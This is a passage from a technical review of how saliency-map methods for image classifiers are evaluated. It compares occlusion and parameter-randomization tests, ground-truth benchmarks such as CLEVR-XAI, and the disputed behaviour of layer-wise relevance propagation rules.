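An occlusion test covers the parts of an image that a saliency map scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Binder and colleagues ran one on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. For each map, they found the 30 square regions with the highest average score and replaced them, one after another, with the matching patches from a blurred copy of the image. They ran the test with regions 8 and 15 pixels wide, so the 30 regions covered at most about 4% and 13%, respectively, of a standard 224 × 224 pixel image.

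A steeper fall in the predicted probability counts as better. In the curves Binder and colleagues published, GBP and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the three gradient methods at both region sizes. (GBP's rule applies to ReLUs, which EfficientNet-B0 does not use, so the evidence on GBP comes mainly from the other two networks.) Binder and colleagues then randomized each network from the output layer down, several layers at a time, and compared maps by SSIM. The gradient methods scored better on this test.

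They found this surprising because they regard the two tests as counterparts, with occlusion gradually corrupting the image and randomization gradually corrupting the network. They attribute the gap partly to noise in the gradient methods, which lowers similarity, and partly to the trained lower layers, which keep it high. Critics of LRP explain the gap differently, arguing that some of its rules produce maps that follow the input too closely.

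### Whether the results contradict each other

A method can do well in one test and badly in the other without either test being wrong. Suppose a network's lower layers respond to three image regions with strengths 5, 3 and 0, and its trained upper layers add these up. The correct contributions are then (5, 3, 0). A method that ignores the upper layers and reports only the strengths gets this exactly right, and covering the regions in its order lowers the output as fast as possible. If random upper layers instead multiply the strengths by −0.5, 2 and 1, the correct contributions become (−2.5, 6, 0), but the method still gives (5, 3, 0).

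Given what Nie and colleagues found about its maps, GBP may be in roughly this position. On a photograph of a single object, a classifier's upper layers probably use much of what the lower layers detect, so GBP could pick the right regions without taking the upper layers into account. It would pick the wrong regions when the upper layers discount something the lower layers respond to strongly.

This disagreement therefore leaves the 2018 finding about GBP intact, but it does undermine using similarity scores to rank methods. Someone who picks a method by its similarity score to learn which regions of a photograph drive a prediction would choose the gradient over GBP and get worse results, as measured by occlusion.

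The gradient's poor result also needs careful interpretation, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and blurring a patch of 225 pixels is not a tiny change. If the output is flat around the image, even a correct gradient will rank the patches badly. But flatness cannot fully explain the result, because IG also did badly, and Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to handle flat regions.

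Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is not a perfect criterion, since it makes images partly implausible and its measurements depend on how the images are altered. They still see an advantage in it because it tests the trained network that people want explained, whereas randomization tests a network that is mostly implausible given the training data. They think it is unclear what practical question about a well-trained network such a test answers.

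This is a good argument against reading similarity as a measure of quality. It is weaker against using randomization to find out what a method responds to, since an unrealistic case can expose a fault that doesn't show in ordinary cases. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C, for example, is accurate in most living rooms, and the fault only shows somewhere colder. Re-initialized weights can also occur in practice. Adebayo and colleagues give accidental re-initialization through a coding error as an example of a real bug in their 2020 study of faulty models.

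### What an occlusion score depends on

The gap counts against randomization only if occlusion is itself trustworthy, and occlusion results depend heavily on what replaces the covered pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 by deletion, a form of occlusion that replaces pixels in order of importance. They tested over 2,000 ImageNet images with several kinds of fill, including noise, constant values and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed a great deal with the fill, as it did on a vision transformer.

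Measures of faithfulness can disagree even on linear models, where nobody disputes how the model works. Take f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (3, 0.5). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 1, so x₁ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 0.5 on average for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, so x₂ matters more. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, gradient × input and IG get the best possible deletion score when deleted features are set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when uniform noise is added instead. All of these maps are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the input.

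A fill should remove information without producing images far from the training data. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tried did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class for an image made entirely of fill. Rankings were more stable for insertion, which starts from the fill and restores the most important pixels first, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score comes from images closer to that data. The test by Binder and colleagues resembles deletion and stops after 30 regions, so unusual images should affect it less, but it used only one kind of fill.

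They chose blur because it removes texture but keeps an image's colours, which makes the altered images less odd. But blurring changes a patch of feathers much more than a patch of clear sky, so a method that simply favours high-contrast areas will tend to choose the patches that blurring changes most. GBP's maps strongly resemble the output of an edge detector, so blurring may suit GBP especially well. The published comparison does not include an edge detector, which would have shown how much of GBP's advantage comes from this effect.

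ImageNet photographs tend to show one main object, and covering it usually lowers the class score. A program that outlined this object without using the classifier could therefore score well on an occlusion test. The program would fail the randomization test, because its maps would not change when the classifier's weights were randomized. This is a good reason to keep both tests. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for the result of at least one of the 2018 sanity checks and at least one faithfulness measure, such as infidelity or a deletion score.

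Occlusion scores also need a comparison with chance. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) provides one for classifiers of semiconductor wafer images by deleting pixels in random order. Lower deletion scores are better. On 198 images, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on a ResNet, against 0.498 for random order, and 0.544 on a DenseNet, against 0.508. Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 test, but here it did little or no better than chance. On a vision transformer, attention rollout, which traces how the network's attention spreads from layer to layer, scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order, so some maps evidently can beat chance on this measure.

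### Scenes with a known answer

Another way to judge maps is to build a task where the relevant pixels are known in advance, which avoids altering the image or the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good map should highlight that sphere. The simplest set has 39,761 questions, each about one object, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

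They measured mass accuracy and rank accuracy on the correctly answered questions. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table lists the averages of both measures alongside the 2018 verdicts. Its last column covers only targets larger than 1,000 pixels.

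| Method | 2018 verdict | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | pass | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | intermediate | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| IG | intermediate | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| GBP | fail | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| LRP (best variant) | not tested in this form | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

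Arras and colleagues call this "exactly the opposite" of the 2018 results. That is fair for the simple questions as a whole, where both methods that failed in 2018 beat both that passed. It is less fair for large targets, where the gradient has higher mass accuracy than GBP, although GBP still has higher rank accuracy (0.63 to 0.55). Grad-CAM's rank accuracy also rises to 0.55 on large targets. Its maps are coarse, so they probably spill over the edges of small objects.

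Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. IG scored 0.71 with the average image colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the black baseline that its inventors used. LRP's best result came from a combination of rules that divides relevance among positive contributions only. Applying ε-LRP, the variant in the 2018 experiments, to every layer gave very poor results. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on these same questions, so the table shows how well each method can do when the correct answers are available for tuning.

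The benchmark has a clear advantage over occlusion on ImageNet because it can show whether a map depends on the question as well as the image. A map that depended only on the image would spread its score over all the objects, whichever one the question was about. GBP put 72% of its score on objects and 58% on the target, so about four fifths of the score on objects fell on the right one. In this network the question enters only above the convolutional layers, so GBP's maps must have depended on the upper layers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that GBP always ignores them, and it fits Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the choice of task can determine whether GBP fails. Randomizing the upper layers of this network would be an interesting test, because random layers could not match "tiny cyan sphere" to a place in the picture.

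The masks are an imperfect standard. They leave out shadows, which could help the network recognize shapes. The network also has to use information from the other objects to some extent to find the one that the question describes, so a faithful map might highlight them too. Arras and colleagues checked the masks with questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The accuracies of the best methods barely changed.

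Other comparisons with masks have a problem that CLEVR-XAI avoids. They use a threshold to turn each saliency map into a binary mask, and the choice of threshold can change how the methods rank. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared maps from seven methods with outlines of skin lesions in 500 images. At a threshold of 0.3, a smoothed version of IG overlapped the lesions better than LIME did (0.198 to 0.157). At 0.7, LIME did better (0.157 to 0.054).

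### Planted faults

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues took another approach by planting known faults in a model and checking whether maps revealed them. The clearest support for their 2018 verdicts came from a VGG-16 with re-initialized upper layers. Guided backpropagation and several related methods missed this fault, including a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses different rules in different layers. This is evidence about a real kind of bug, but it doesn't independently support the randomization test, because that test also works by re-initializing layers.

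The other faults give the test much less support. In the network that recognized backgrounds instead of animals, IG (0.70) and gradient × input (0.69) matched the mask of the background better than the gradient and GBP did. The LRP variant that had failed with the re-initialized VGG-16 scored 0.69, so its insensitivity to the upper layers did not stop it from finding the background. However, the score can depend heavily on the choice of mask. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 with this mask and 0.98 with an alternative one.

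No method did well with mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared maps of the same image from networks trained with its correct label and with its incorrect one. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including those whose maps change readily when the weights are randomized. This similarity could be correct, since a network that learns the wrong label for a dog may still rely on the part of the image that shows the dog.

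People also do not always notice a fault that can be found in the maps. The study's participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for one that relied on the background. With IG maps, it was 3 for both models, although IG had matched the background mask better than the gradient had.

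### Recent benchmarks that run both tests

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) ran faithfulness and randomization tests on nine methods, using four ImageNet classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. Their randomization score is the rank correlation between maps from the trained network and maps from a randomized one.

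| Method | Faithfulness | Similarity after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| IBA | 0.455 | −0.222 |
| NEMt | 0.423 | 0.186 |
| RISE | 0.422 | −0.017 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | −0.082 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.386 | 0.138 |
| IG | 0.374 | 0.016 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.015 |
| Gradient | 0.294 | 0.075 |

The similarity and faithfulness rankings have little in common. NEMt has the highest similarity, so it ranks worst on that measure, but it ranks third for faithfulness. Grad-SHAP has almost no similarity but ranks second from last for faithfulness. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.17 if lower similarity counts as better, and −0.47 if similarity closer to zero counts as better. With only nine methods, neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

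All nine similarities are low, so all nine methods pass if the check is treated as pass or fail. This is consistent with Binder and colleagues' claim that the scores cannot separate methods that pass. The benchmark does not test the original gap because it includes neither GBP nor LRP. Some methods also ran on only some of the networks, which makes the averages less comparable.

Ra-NEM, the method that Møller and colleagues propose, trains a second network to produce the maps. The insertion and deletion curves are that network's training goal, so Ra-NEM's first place for faithfulness partly reflects its training, though it came only fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues take its low similarity to mean that it has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. But the second network works from the classifier's internal features, so randomizing the classifier would scramble its input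 and change the maps even if it had learned only to outline objects.

They also tested three methods on one network with three different fills. The scores changed a lot (Ra-NEM's fell from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blur), but the order of the methods stayed the same. This is more reassuring than the results of Picard and colleagues, though three methods with large differences between them can easily stay in the same order.

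For LRP, *Playing the Network Backward* reports the closest recent counterpart to the original gap. On ViT-B/16, the LRP map that changed least under randomization clearly beat the gradient at pixel flipping, another form of occlusion. It scored 6.97 over the first 20% of flips, compared with 8.08 for the gradient (lower is better). AttnLRP, an LRP variant designed for transformers, had the best score, 6.43. On VGG-16, ε-LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.341 after randomization, and pixel flipping also favoured it.

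The gap thus appears on newer architectures and with a different way of altering the image, but the evidence is not yet very independent. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin took part in this benchmark, in CLEVR-XAI and in the paper by Binder and colleagues. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote CLEVR-XAI and the Binder paper, also helped invent LRP, which performs best in CLEVR-XAI.

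## The disputed verdict on layer-wise relevance propagation

Critics of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) argue that its maps do not reflect the upper layers of a network. Its developers reply that a faithful map should keep much of its structure when those layers change. Part of the disagreement arises because LRP is a family of rules. Some amount to gradient × input, others discard every negative contribution, and many users mix several rules in one network. Saying that "LRP fails" therefore means little without specifying the rule and often the network.

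### The rules

Each rule determines how a neuron k divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Let zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ be the contribution of input neuron i to neuron k, and let a superscript + or − mark the positive or negative part of a number. The last column of the table shows what three inputs receive from a neuron with relevance 6 if they contribute 5, 3 and −2.

| Rule | Share of k's relevance that goes to i | Example |
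|---|---|---|
| Basic (z rule, LRP-0) | zᵢₖ / Σₕzₕₖ | 5, 3, −2 |
| ε | zᵢₖ / (Σₕzₕₖ + ε·sign(Σₕzₕₖ)) | almost the same, for small ε |
| αβ, with α − β = 1 | α·zᵢₖ⁺/Σₕzₕₖ⁺ − β·zᵢₖ⁻/Σₕzₕₖ⁻ | α = 2, β = 1: 7.5, 4.5, −6 |
| α1β0 (z⁺ rule) | zᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕzₕₖ⁺ | 3.75, 2.25, 0 |
| γ | aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕaₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) | γ = 1: 4.3, 2.6, −0.9 |

The scores add up to 6 or very nearly 6 in every row, but each rule divides that total differently among the inputs. α1β0 leaves out the input with a negative contribution, while α2β1 gives that input three times its actual contribution. The γ rule, given here in the form used in *Hidden Monotonicity*, is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0. As γ grows, it approaches α1β0, provided the activations are not negative.

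The basic rule gives the same map as gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases. Suppose each neuron k in some layer has relevance aₖgₖ, where aₖ is its activation and gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to aₖ. If k is active, aₖ equals the sum of the contributions k receives, so it cancels with that sum in the rule's denominator. Neuron i in the layer below then receives aᵢ × Σₖwᵢₖgₖ, summed over the active neurons. This is the activation of i times the derivative of the output with respect to it, so relevance has the same form in every layer down to the pixels.

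A variant that Binder and colleagues used in their occlusion experiments is also close to the basic rule. It is an αβ rule that chooses β separately for each neuron, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance it passes on, β/(1 + β), equals the ratio N/P of the neuron's negative to positive contributions. This gives β = N/(P − N), which reduces the αβ formula to zᵢₖ/Σₕzₕₖ. In the example, β is 1/3 and the scores are again 5, 3 and −2. Binder and colleagues cap β at 3, so the two rules differ only for neurons whose negative contributions exceed three quarters of the positive ones.

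Composites use different rules in different layers, commonly the basic or ε rule in the fully connected layers at the top and an αβ or γ rule in the convolutional layers. In their VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in the convolutional layers, decreasing γ layer by layer from 1 to 0.01.

In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested only one LRP rule, the ε rule. In an appendix, they plot its rank correlations on MNIST under top-down randomization, with and without absolute values, beside those of the related method DeepLIFT. They do not list the ε rule among the methods that fail. By the algebra above, it should behave much like gradient × input, which had an intermediate result. The paper therefore does not support a general claim that LRP fails the test.

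### Why rules that keep only positive contributions converge

The case against LRP comes mainly from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's *When Explanations Lie* (2020). They tested LRP and several related methods on 200 images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Under α1β0, each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column describes how one neuron divides its relevance, so its entries sum to 1. Multiplying two such matrices takes weighted averages of the columns of the one nearer the image, and these averages are closer together than the original columns. Suppose a layer has two neurons that divide their relevance as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). These columns differ by 0.3 in each entry, but the difference falls to 0.09 after two such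 layers and to less than 0.001 after six. The product approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of a single pattern. The relevance from the upper layers then affects only the strength and overall sign of that pattern.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks are finite, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, non-negative random matrices reached a single pattern, to within rounding error, after seven steps. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image, because each step spreads relevance only to neighbouring positions.

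The proof does not cover αβ rules with β above zero, because their matrices contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence directly and found it for α2β1, which they describe as the most commonly used setting. The α5β4 setting converged less strongly on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier. The basic rule did not converge.

A comparison with DeepLIFT supports their explanation. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the outputs for an image and for a reference input. Like the αβ rule, it separates positive from negative contributions, but it lets them influence each other as it propagates them back toward the input. DeepLIFT did not converge until Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, changing nothing else.

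They also ran top-down randomization. For the converging methods, the SSIM between the original and new maps stayed close to 1 even after they randomized some of VGG-16's convolutional layers, and the methods split the same way on ResNet-50. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire α1β0 map, so they compared both the map and its negative with the original and kept the higher SSIM. Keeping the higher score hides a real response to the weights, though a sign that applies to the whole map cannot show which pixels mattered.

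While repeating the 2018 experiment, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps from guided backpropagation (GBP) and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The 2018 finding that GBP's maps did not change even in a completely random network is therefore unreliable. It also conflicts with the results of Nie and colleagues, whose GBP maps differed between a random and a trained VGG-16. The more limited criticism of GBP still holds, because its maps in Sixt and colleagues' experiment stayed the same when only the last layer of VGG-16 was random.

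### Evidence that leaves the weights alone

Most objections to the randomization test concern its comparison of a trained network with a randomized one. These objections mostly do not apply to Sixt and colleagues' other evidence, which comes from single trained networks with unchanged weights.

One experiment compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The converging methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Some similarity is reasonable, since all the logits use the same image and share every layer except the last set of weights. The other methods' scores suggest how much similarity the shared image and layers produce.

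The clearest example is a pair of α1β0 maps from VGG-16, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues rescaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1 and reported an L1 difference (based on the absolute differences between pixels) of 0.000371. Even if that is an average per pixel, it is less than 0.04% of the range.

Two such similar maps are unlikely to both be correct. α1β0 divides each logit completely among the pixels, so if the maps for two classes differ only in scale, a given patch accounts for the same percentage of both logits. Covering the patch should then lower both by that percentage, so covering part of the image could never change which of the two classes scores higher. But in a photograph of a cat beside a dog, covering the cat ought to shift a working classifier towards the dog.

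This result comes from only one image, but another experiment gives reason to expect it on many others. Sixt and colleagues took a trained network, replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, and propagated them down using each method's usual rule. They did this with five random vectors for each of the 200 images and measured the cosine similarity between the results. If a method carries information down from the upper layers, different starting vectors should give different results. For every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the similarity reached at least 0.99. In the CIFAR-10 network, the median for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

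The random vectors contained both positive and negative numbers, which makes this a demanding test because mixed signs can partly cancel the dominant pattern and reveal smaller differences. Real α1β0 relevance for a positive logit has no negative values, so it should converge more readily.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position in the image, so it doesn't measure how relevance is distributed across positions. A value of 1 means the channels at that position always receive relevance in the same proportions, but the total at one position could still rise while the total at another falls. The upper layers might therefore shift a map's emphasis from the cat to the dog. For pure α1β0, the comparison between classes rules this out, since the complete maps hardly differed.

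### Composites on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

This difference between positions matters a great deal for composites. Sixt and colleagues tested composites that use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule (α = 1 or 2) in the convolutional layers. Other researchers had reported that such composites respond better to the choice of class.

Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change the composite maps. Relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, where the basic rule applied, but it began to converge as soon as it entered the convolutional layers. The upper layers could therefore make whole regions brighter or darker, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. Such a map could help a user tell whether the network relied on a bird or on the branch, but any distinction it shows between the beak and the feathers beside it comes mostly from the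 lower layers.

The same composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has one fully connected layer, preceded by an averaging step that weights all positions of the last convolutional grid equally, so every position starts with the same gradient vector. Because the grid is only 7 × 7, a few 3 × 3 convolutions mix relevance from all over the image, and the whole map converges. The same composites can therefore give a partly informative map on one architecture and a nearly fixed one on another.

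Sixt and colleagues also discuss contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. The result does depend more on the class. But if the two maps are almost identical, the method displays a tiny remainder after rescaling, and the convergence in the layers below is still there. (The competitive version of LRP by Gupta and Arora also compares classes only after the rule has produced their maps.)

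### The defence from LRP's developers

At least four of the six researchers who wrote the critique by Binder and colleagues had also worked on the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. They defend LRP by pointing to what the lower layers and skip connections preserve when only the upper layers are random.

This is a good reply to an inference from high similarity alone, but it does not account for the results from unchanged networks. Binder and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues once, as one of two groups that suggest discarding methods that do poorly on the randomization test, and do not discuss the comparison between classes or the random relevance vectors.

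Their argument could be extended to these results, since two logits of one network also share its lower layers. But it covers only the pixels that don't affect the lower layers' output, so it would not predict the same distribution of scores over the other pixels. The basic rule also counts against this extension, because it sends relevance down through the same trained layers as α1β0, yet different starting vectors stay distinct. If the lower layers made all faithful maps agree, gradient × input should converge too. A defender could answer that gradients describe only tiny changes to the image, and that larger changes may have more similar effects across classes. Covering patches of the image and comparing the changes in several logits would test that.

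One of Binder and colleagues' observations fits both accounts. Their map of VGG-16's summed activations at layer 12 resembles the maps for its logits, which they take as a sign that the lower layers had filtered the image. But explaining the summed activations amounts to replacing the relevance from the upper layers with the activations themselves, much as Sixt and colleagues replaced it with random numbers. One would also expect similar maps if the rule had lost most of the information from those layers.

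Their ResNet-34 experiment is better evidence for the defence. It used an αβ rule in the convolutional layers and the ε rule in the fully connected layer, a composite similar to those that converged on ResNet-50. Yet the part of the map that passed through the randomized weights changed strongly. If convergence had been complete, only the strength or sign of that part could have changed. If its pattern also changed, information from the top block must have reached the pixels.

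The tests by Arras and colleagues on generated scenes support the same conclusion. The best LRP variant there kept only positive contributions, yet it found the object that the question was about, which a map without any information from the upper layers could not have done. This is consistent with the analysis by Sixt and colleagues, because convolutional layers can converge at each position while the upper layers still determine which positions receive the most relevance. A map that keeps only positive contributions can therefore still find the right region, depending on how much the network mixes positions as relevance passes back to the input.

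Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that insensitivity to the upper layers may do little harm in some applications. Their example is a study that used α1β0 to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain, so local features may be enough to predict it, and the scan contains no conflicting evidence that could be mistaken for signs of the disease in the map.

### Maps as a record of the input

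Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that LRP maps show the input information a model uses in its decision, and should not be read as importance scores. They use "LRP" to mean only the α1β0 rule, which they analyse together with GBP and two related methods.

On this account, the methods all remove terms from the gradient's backward signal in a way that increases the signal's inner product with the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call any such method a negative filtering rule. Their main theorem concerns a random network with one hidden layer, whose weight vectors have mean zero and favour no direction. If the network has enough filters, a negative filtering rule approximately reproduces the input, apart from scale. Nie and colleagues had shown this for GBP with normally distributed weights, so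 the new theorem covers more methods and more weight distributions.

The α1β0 rule ends by multiplying the backward signal by the image, but the theorem describes the signal before that step. One can also calculate the signal for normally distributed weights, ignoring the rule's normalization, as Zheng and colleagues do. Among the active neurons, the average positive part of the weight on pixel i is proportional to 1 + xᵢ/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The signal is therefore a constant plus a faint copy of the image. When software rescales the signal to run from 0 to 1, the constant is removed and the result looks like the image.

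A further theorem, intended to support a claim about deeper networks, also covers one hidden layer, this time with orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. If the signal arriving from above already matches the hidden activations, the resulting map matches the input at least as well as it would with a random signal. Zheng and colleagues infer that the match carries over from layer to layer and that random upper layers do not disturb it. Random weights nearly meet the theorem's conditions, but the trained weights of VGG-16 meet them less well.

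Their measurements on VGG-16 agree with this account. They started with the gradient and switched the layers to a filtering rule one at a time, from the top down. With each switch, the cosine similarity between map and image rose, and it was clearly higher in a random network than in a trained one. In the trained network, backgrounds such as leaves and branches faded from the maps while the edges of the bird remained.

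Zheng and colleagues also tested their theory against Binder and colleagues' argument that large activations explain the similarity between maps. They started the backward pass once from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and once from only the smallest 10% of its nonzero activations. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers, but from high layers they were practically the same and both matched the original map. So the size of the activations can't explain why the maps from high layers stay the same. This result agrees with Sixt and colleagues' random-vector experiment, where the values fed in at the top also hardly affected the map.

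Zheng and colleagues' experiment against the rank-one account is less convincing. They deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layers and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. They conclude that the methods respond to some changes in the upper layers, which they take the earlier theory to rule out. But the theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not cover matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights can easily produce both. Even if relevance converges within each position, the map could also change when relevance reaches only a few positions.

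Zheng and colleagues then test whether a map alone contains enough information to reproduce the model's decision. They feed the map back into the network as if it were an image and measure how much the evidence for the class changes. With a ResNet-18 that was 92.47% accurate on CIFAR-10, the images fell into two groups. In one, the map nearly reproduced the original evidence, while in the other the evidence changed a great deal. The network classified the first group correctly more often. The team also planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network output a chosen class. The map alone was enough to reproduce the decision for two kinds of backdoor but not for two others. All these experiments used GBP, so they support the new reading of α1β0 only by analogy.

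This reading of LRP explains the behaviour that critics complain about. If a map shows which parts of the image got through the network's filters, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should be the same, because the same information got through. It also explains why such maps do well when researchers cover the highest-scoring pixels, since those pixels feed many active neurons and removing them disturbs almost any decision.

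But the new claim gives up LRP's original aim of dividing one output score among the pixels. People use LRP to ask why a network chose a particular class, and a map that is the same for every class cannot answer that. The claim that the maps show the information a decision uses also seems too strong. Random upper layers use the information from below quite differently from trained ones, yet the maps barely change. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that the maps show what information is available to the upper layers.

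### The same rule on a rewritten network

A recent variant, SplitLRP, shows how much can depend on the form of the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* rewrites a trained ReLU network f as the difference g − h of two networks that contain only non-negative weights. The rewriting uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b and leaves the outputs unchanged. SplitLRP then applies the ε rule to the rewritten network, starting from the output of g for the chosen class.

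Randomizing VGG-16's last three layers left SplitLRP's rank correlation at about 1.00 in all four configurations tested, compared with 0.08 for gradient × input on the original network. On that network, the ε rule would give nearly the same map as gradient × input, so almost the same formula leads to opposite results depending on which version of the network it is applied to and whether it explains f or only g.

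*Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the insensitivity to exploding gradients in the rewritten network, which make changes in the last layers insignificant. The rank-one theorem suggests a more direct reason. When weights and activations are all non-negative, there are no negative contributions to separate, so the ε rule becomes α1β0 apart from the tiny ε. SplitLRP then multiplies a chain of non-negative matrices, the case Sixt and colleagues analysed.

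The similarity measures again give conflicting results. SSIM was lower for SplitLRP (0.45 to 0.56) than for gradient × input (0.62), which on its own would suggest that SplitLRP is more sensitive. But a rank correlation of 1.00 means that the pixels kept their order, and a change of scale could be enough to lower SSIM this far. For example, multiplying every score in a map by 2.5 gives an SSIM of about 0.48, ignoring the small constants in the formula.

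SplitLRP also did well on a test of the trained network. With maps taken at layer 7, it scored 2.29 for how far the class logit fell as the top fifth of the pixels were removed, where higher is better. IG scored 1.85 and a random order 1.59. Evidently, a method can find pixels that matter even if its ranking of them barely depends on the last three layers. The paper uses ordinary LRP with the γ rule as a baseline elsewhere but does not include it in the randomization results, so we cannot tell from them how that rule would have done.

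### Verdicts by rule and by kind of evidence

| Rule | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and ε | Behaves like gradient × input; relevance vectors stay distinct | No sign that it ignores the upper layers |
| α1β0 in every layer | Rank-one theorem; nearly the same map for different classes | Does not explain a particular class |
| α2β1 in every layer | Relevance vectors converge, though the theorem does not apply | Probably has the same fault |
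| α5β4 in every layer | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50; noisy maps | Depends on the network |
| Basic rule above, αβ below | Upper layers adjust regions on VGG-16; whole map converges on ResNet-50 | Can compare regions on VGG-16, unreliable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule above, γ below | Structure persists in three photographs | Open |
| SplitLRP | Rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomization of three layers | Insensitive to those layers |

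The evidence from randomized weights would not be enough to judge α1β0 or the composites, because the lower layers could account for part of the similarity between maps. The decisive evidence against α1β0 is that its maps hardly change when the user asks about another class in the same network. This verdict is compatible with the good results in occlusion tests and generated scenes, which show that LRP maps often highlight regions that matter. In the generated scenes, a composite even highlighted the region that mattered for one particular question.

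The main gap in the evidence concerns γ composites. Binder and colleagues used one in their VGG-16 experiment, but Sixt and colleagues tested only αβ composites. The γ rule keeps some negative relevance, which Sixt and colleagues consider essential for avoiding convergence. With γ as low as 0.01, it is almost the same as the basic rule. Comparing its maps for different classes and testing its response to random relevance vectors would show whether it keeps enough negative relevance to avoid convergence.

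## What a pass or a fail can still show

Critics and defenders of the parameter randomization test agree on more than their dispute suggests. Binder and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the principle behind the test, and that the similarity score should serve only as "a binary test" of whether randomization affects the maps. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* takes a similar position, but Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent. Adebayo and colleagues judged methods by curves and pictures rather than ranking them.

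The case against ranking saliency methods by their similarity scores is that nobody knows what the best score is. Suppose the correct maps for a trained and a randomized network have a similarity of 0.4, because both networks depend on some of the same pixels. A perfect method would then score 0.4. A method that scores 0.1 must have got at least one of the two maps wrong, yet a ranking that favors low similarity places it above the perfect method, and noisy maps can easily score that low. Even a method that scores 0.4 could have produced two wrong maps that happen to be that similar.

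Binary use avoids this problem only if there is a sensible line between a pass and a fail.

### The missing threshold

Taken literally, the binary test is almost impossible to fail. If a method involves no randomness, one changed pixel proves that its maps depend on the weights. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies roughly this standard and concludes that all ten of its methods pass, including GBP and the α1β0 rule of LRP. Only something like an edge detector, which never uses the network, would fail.

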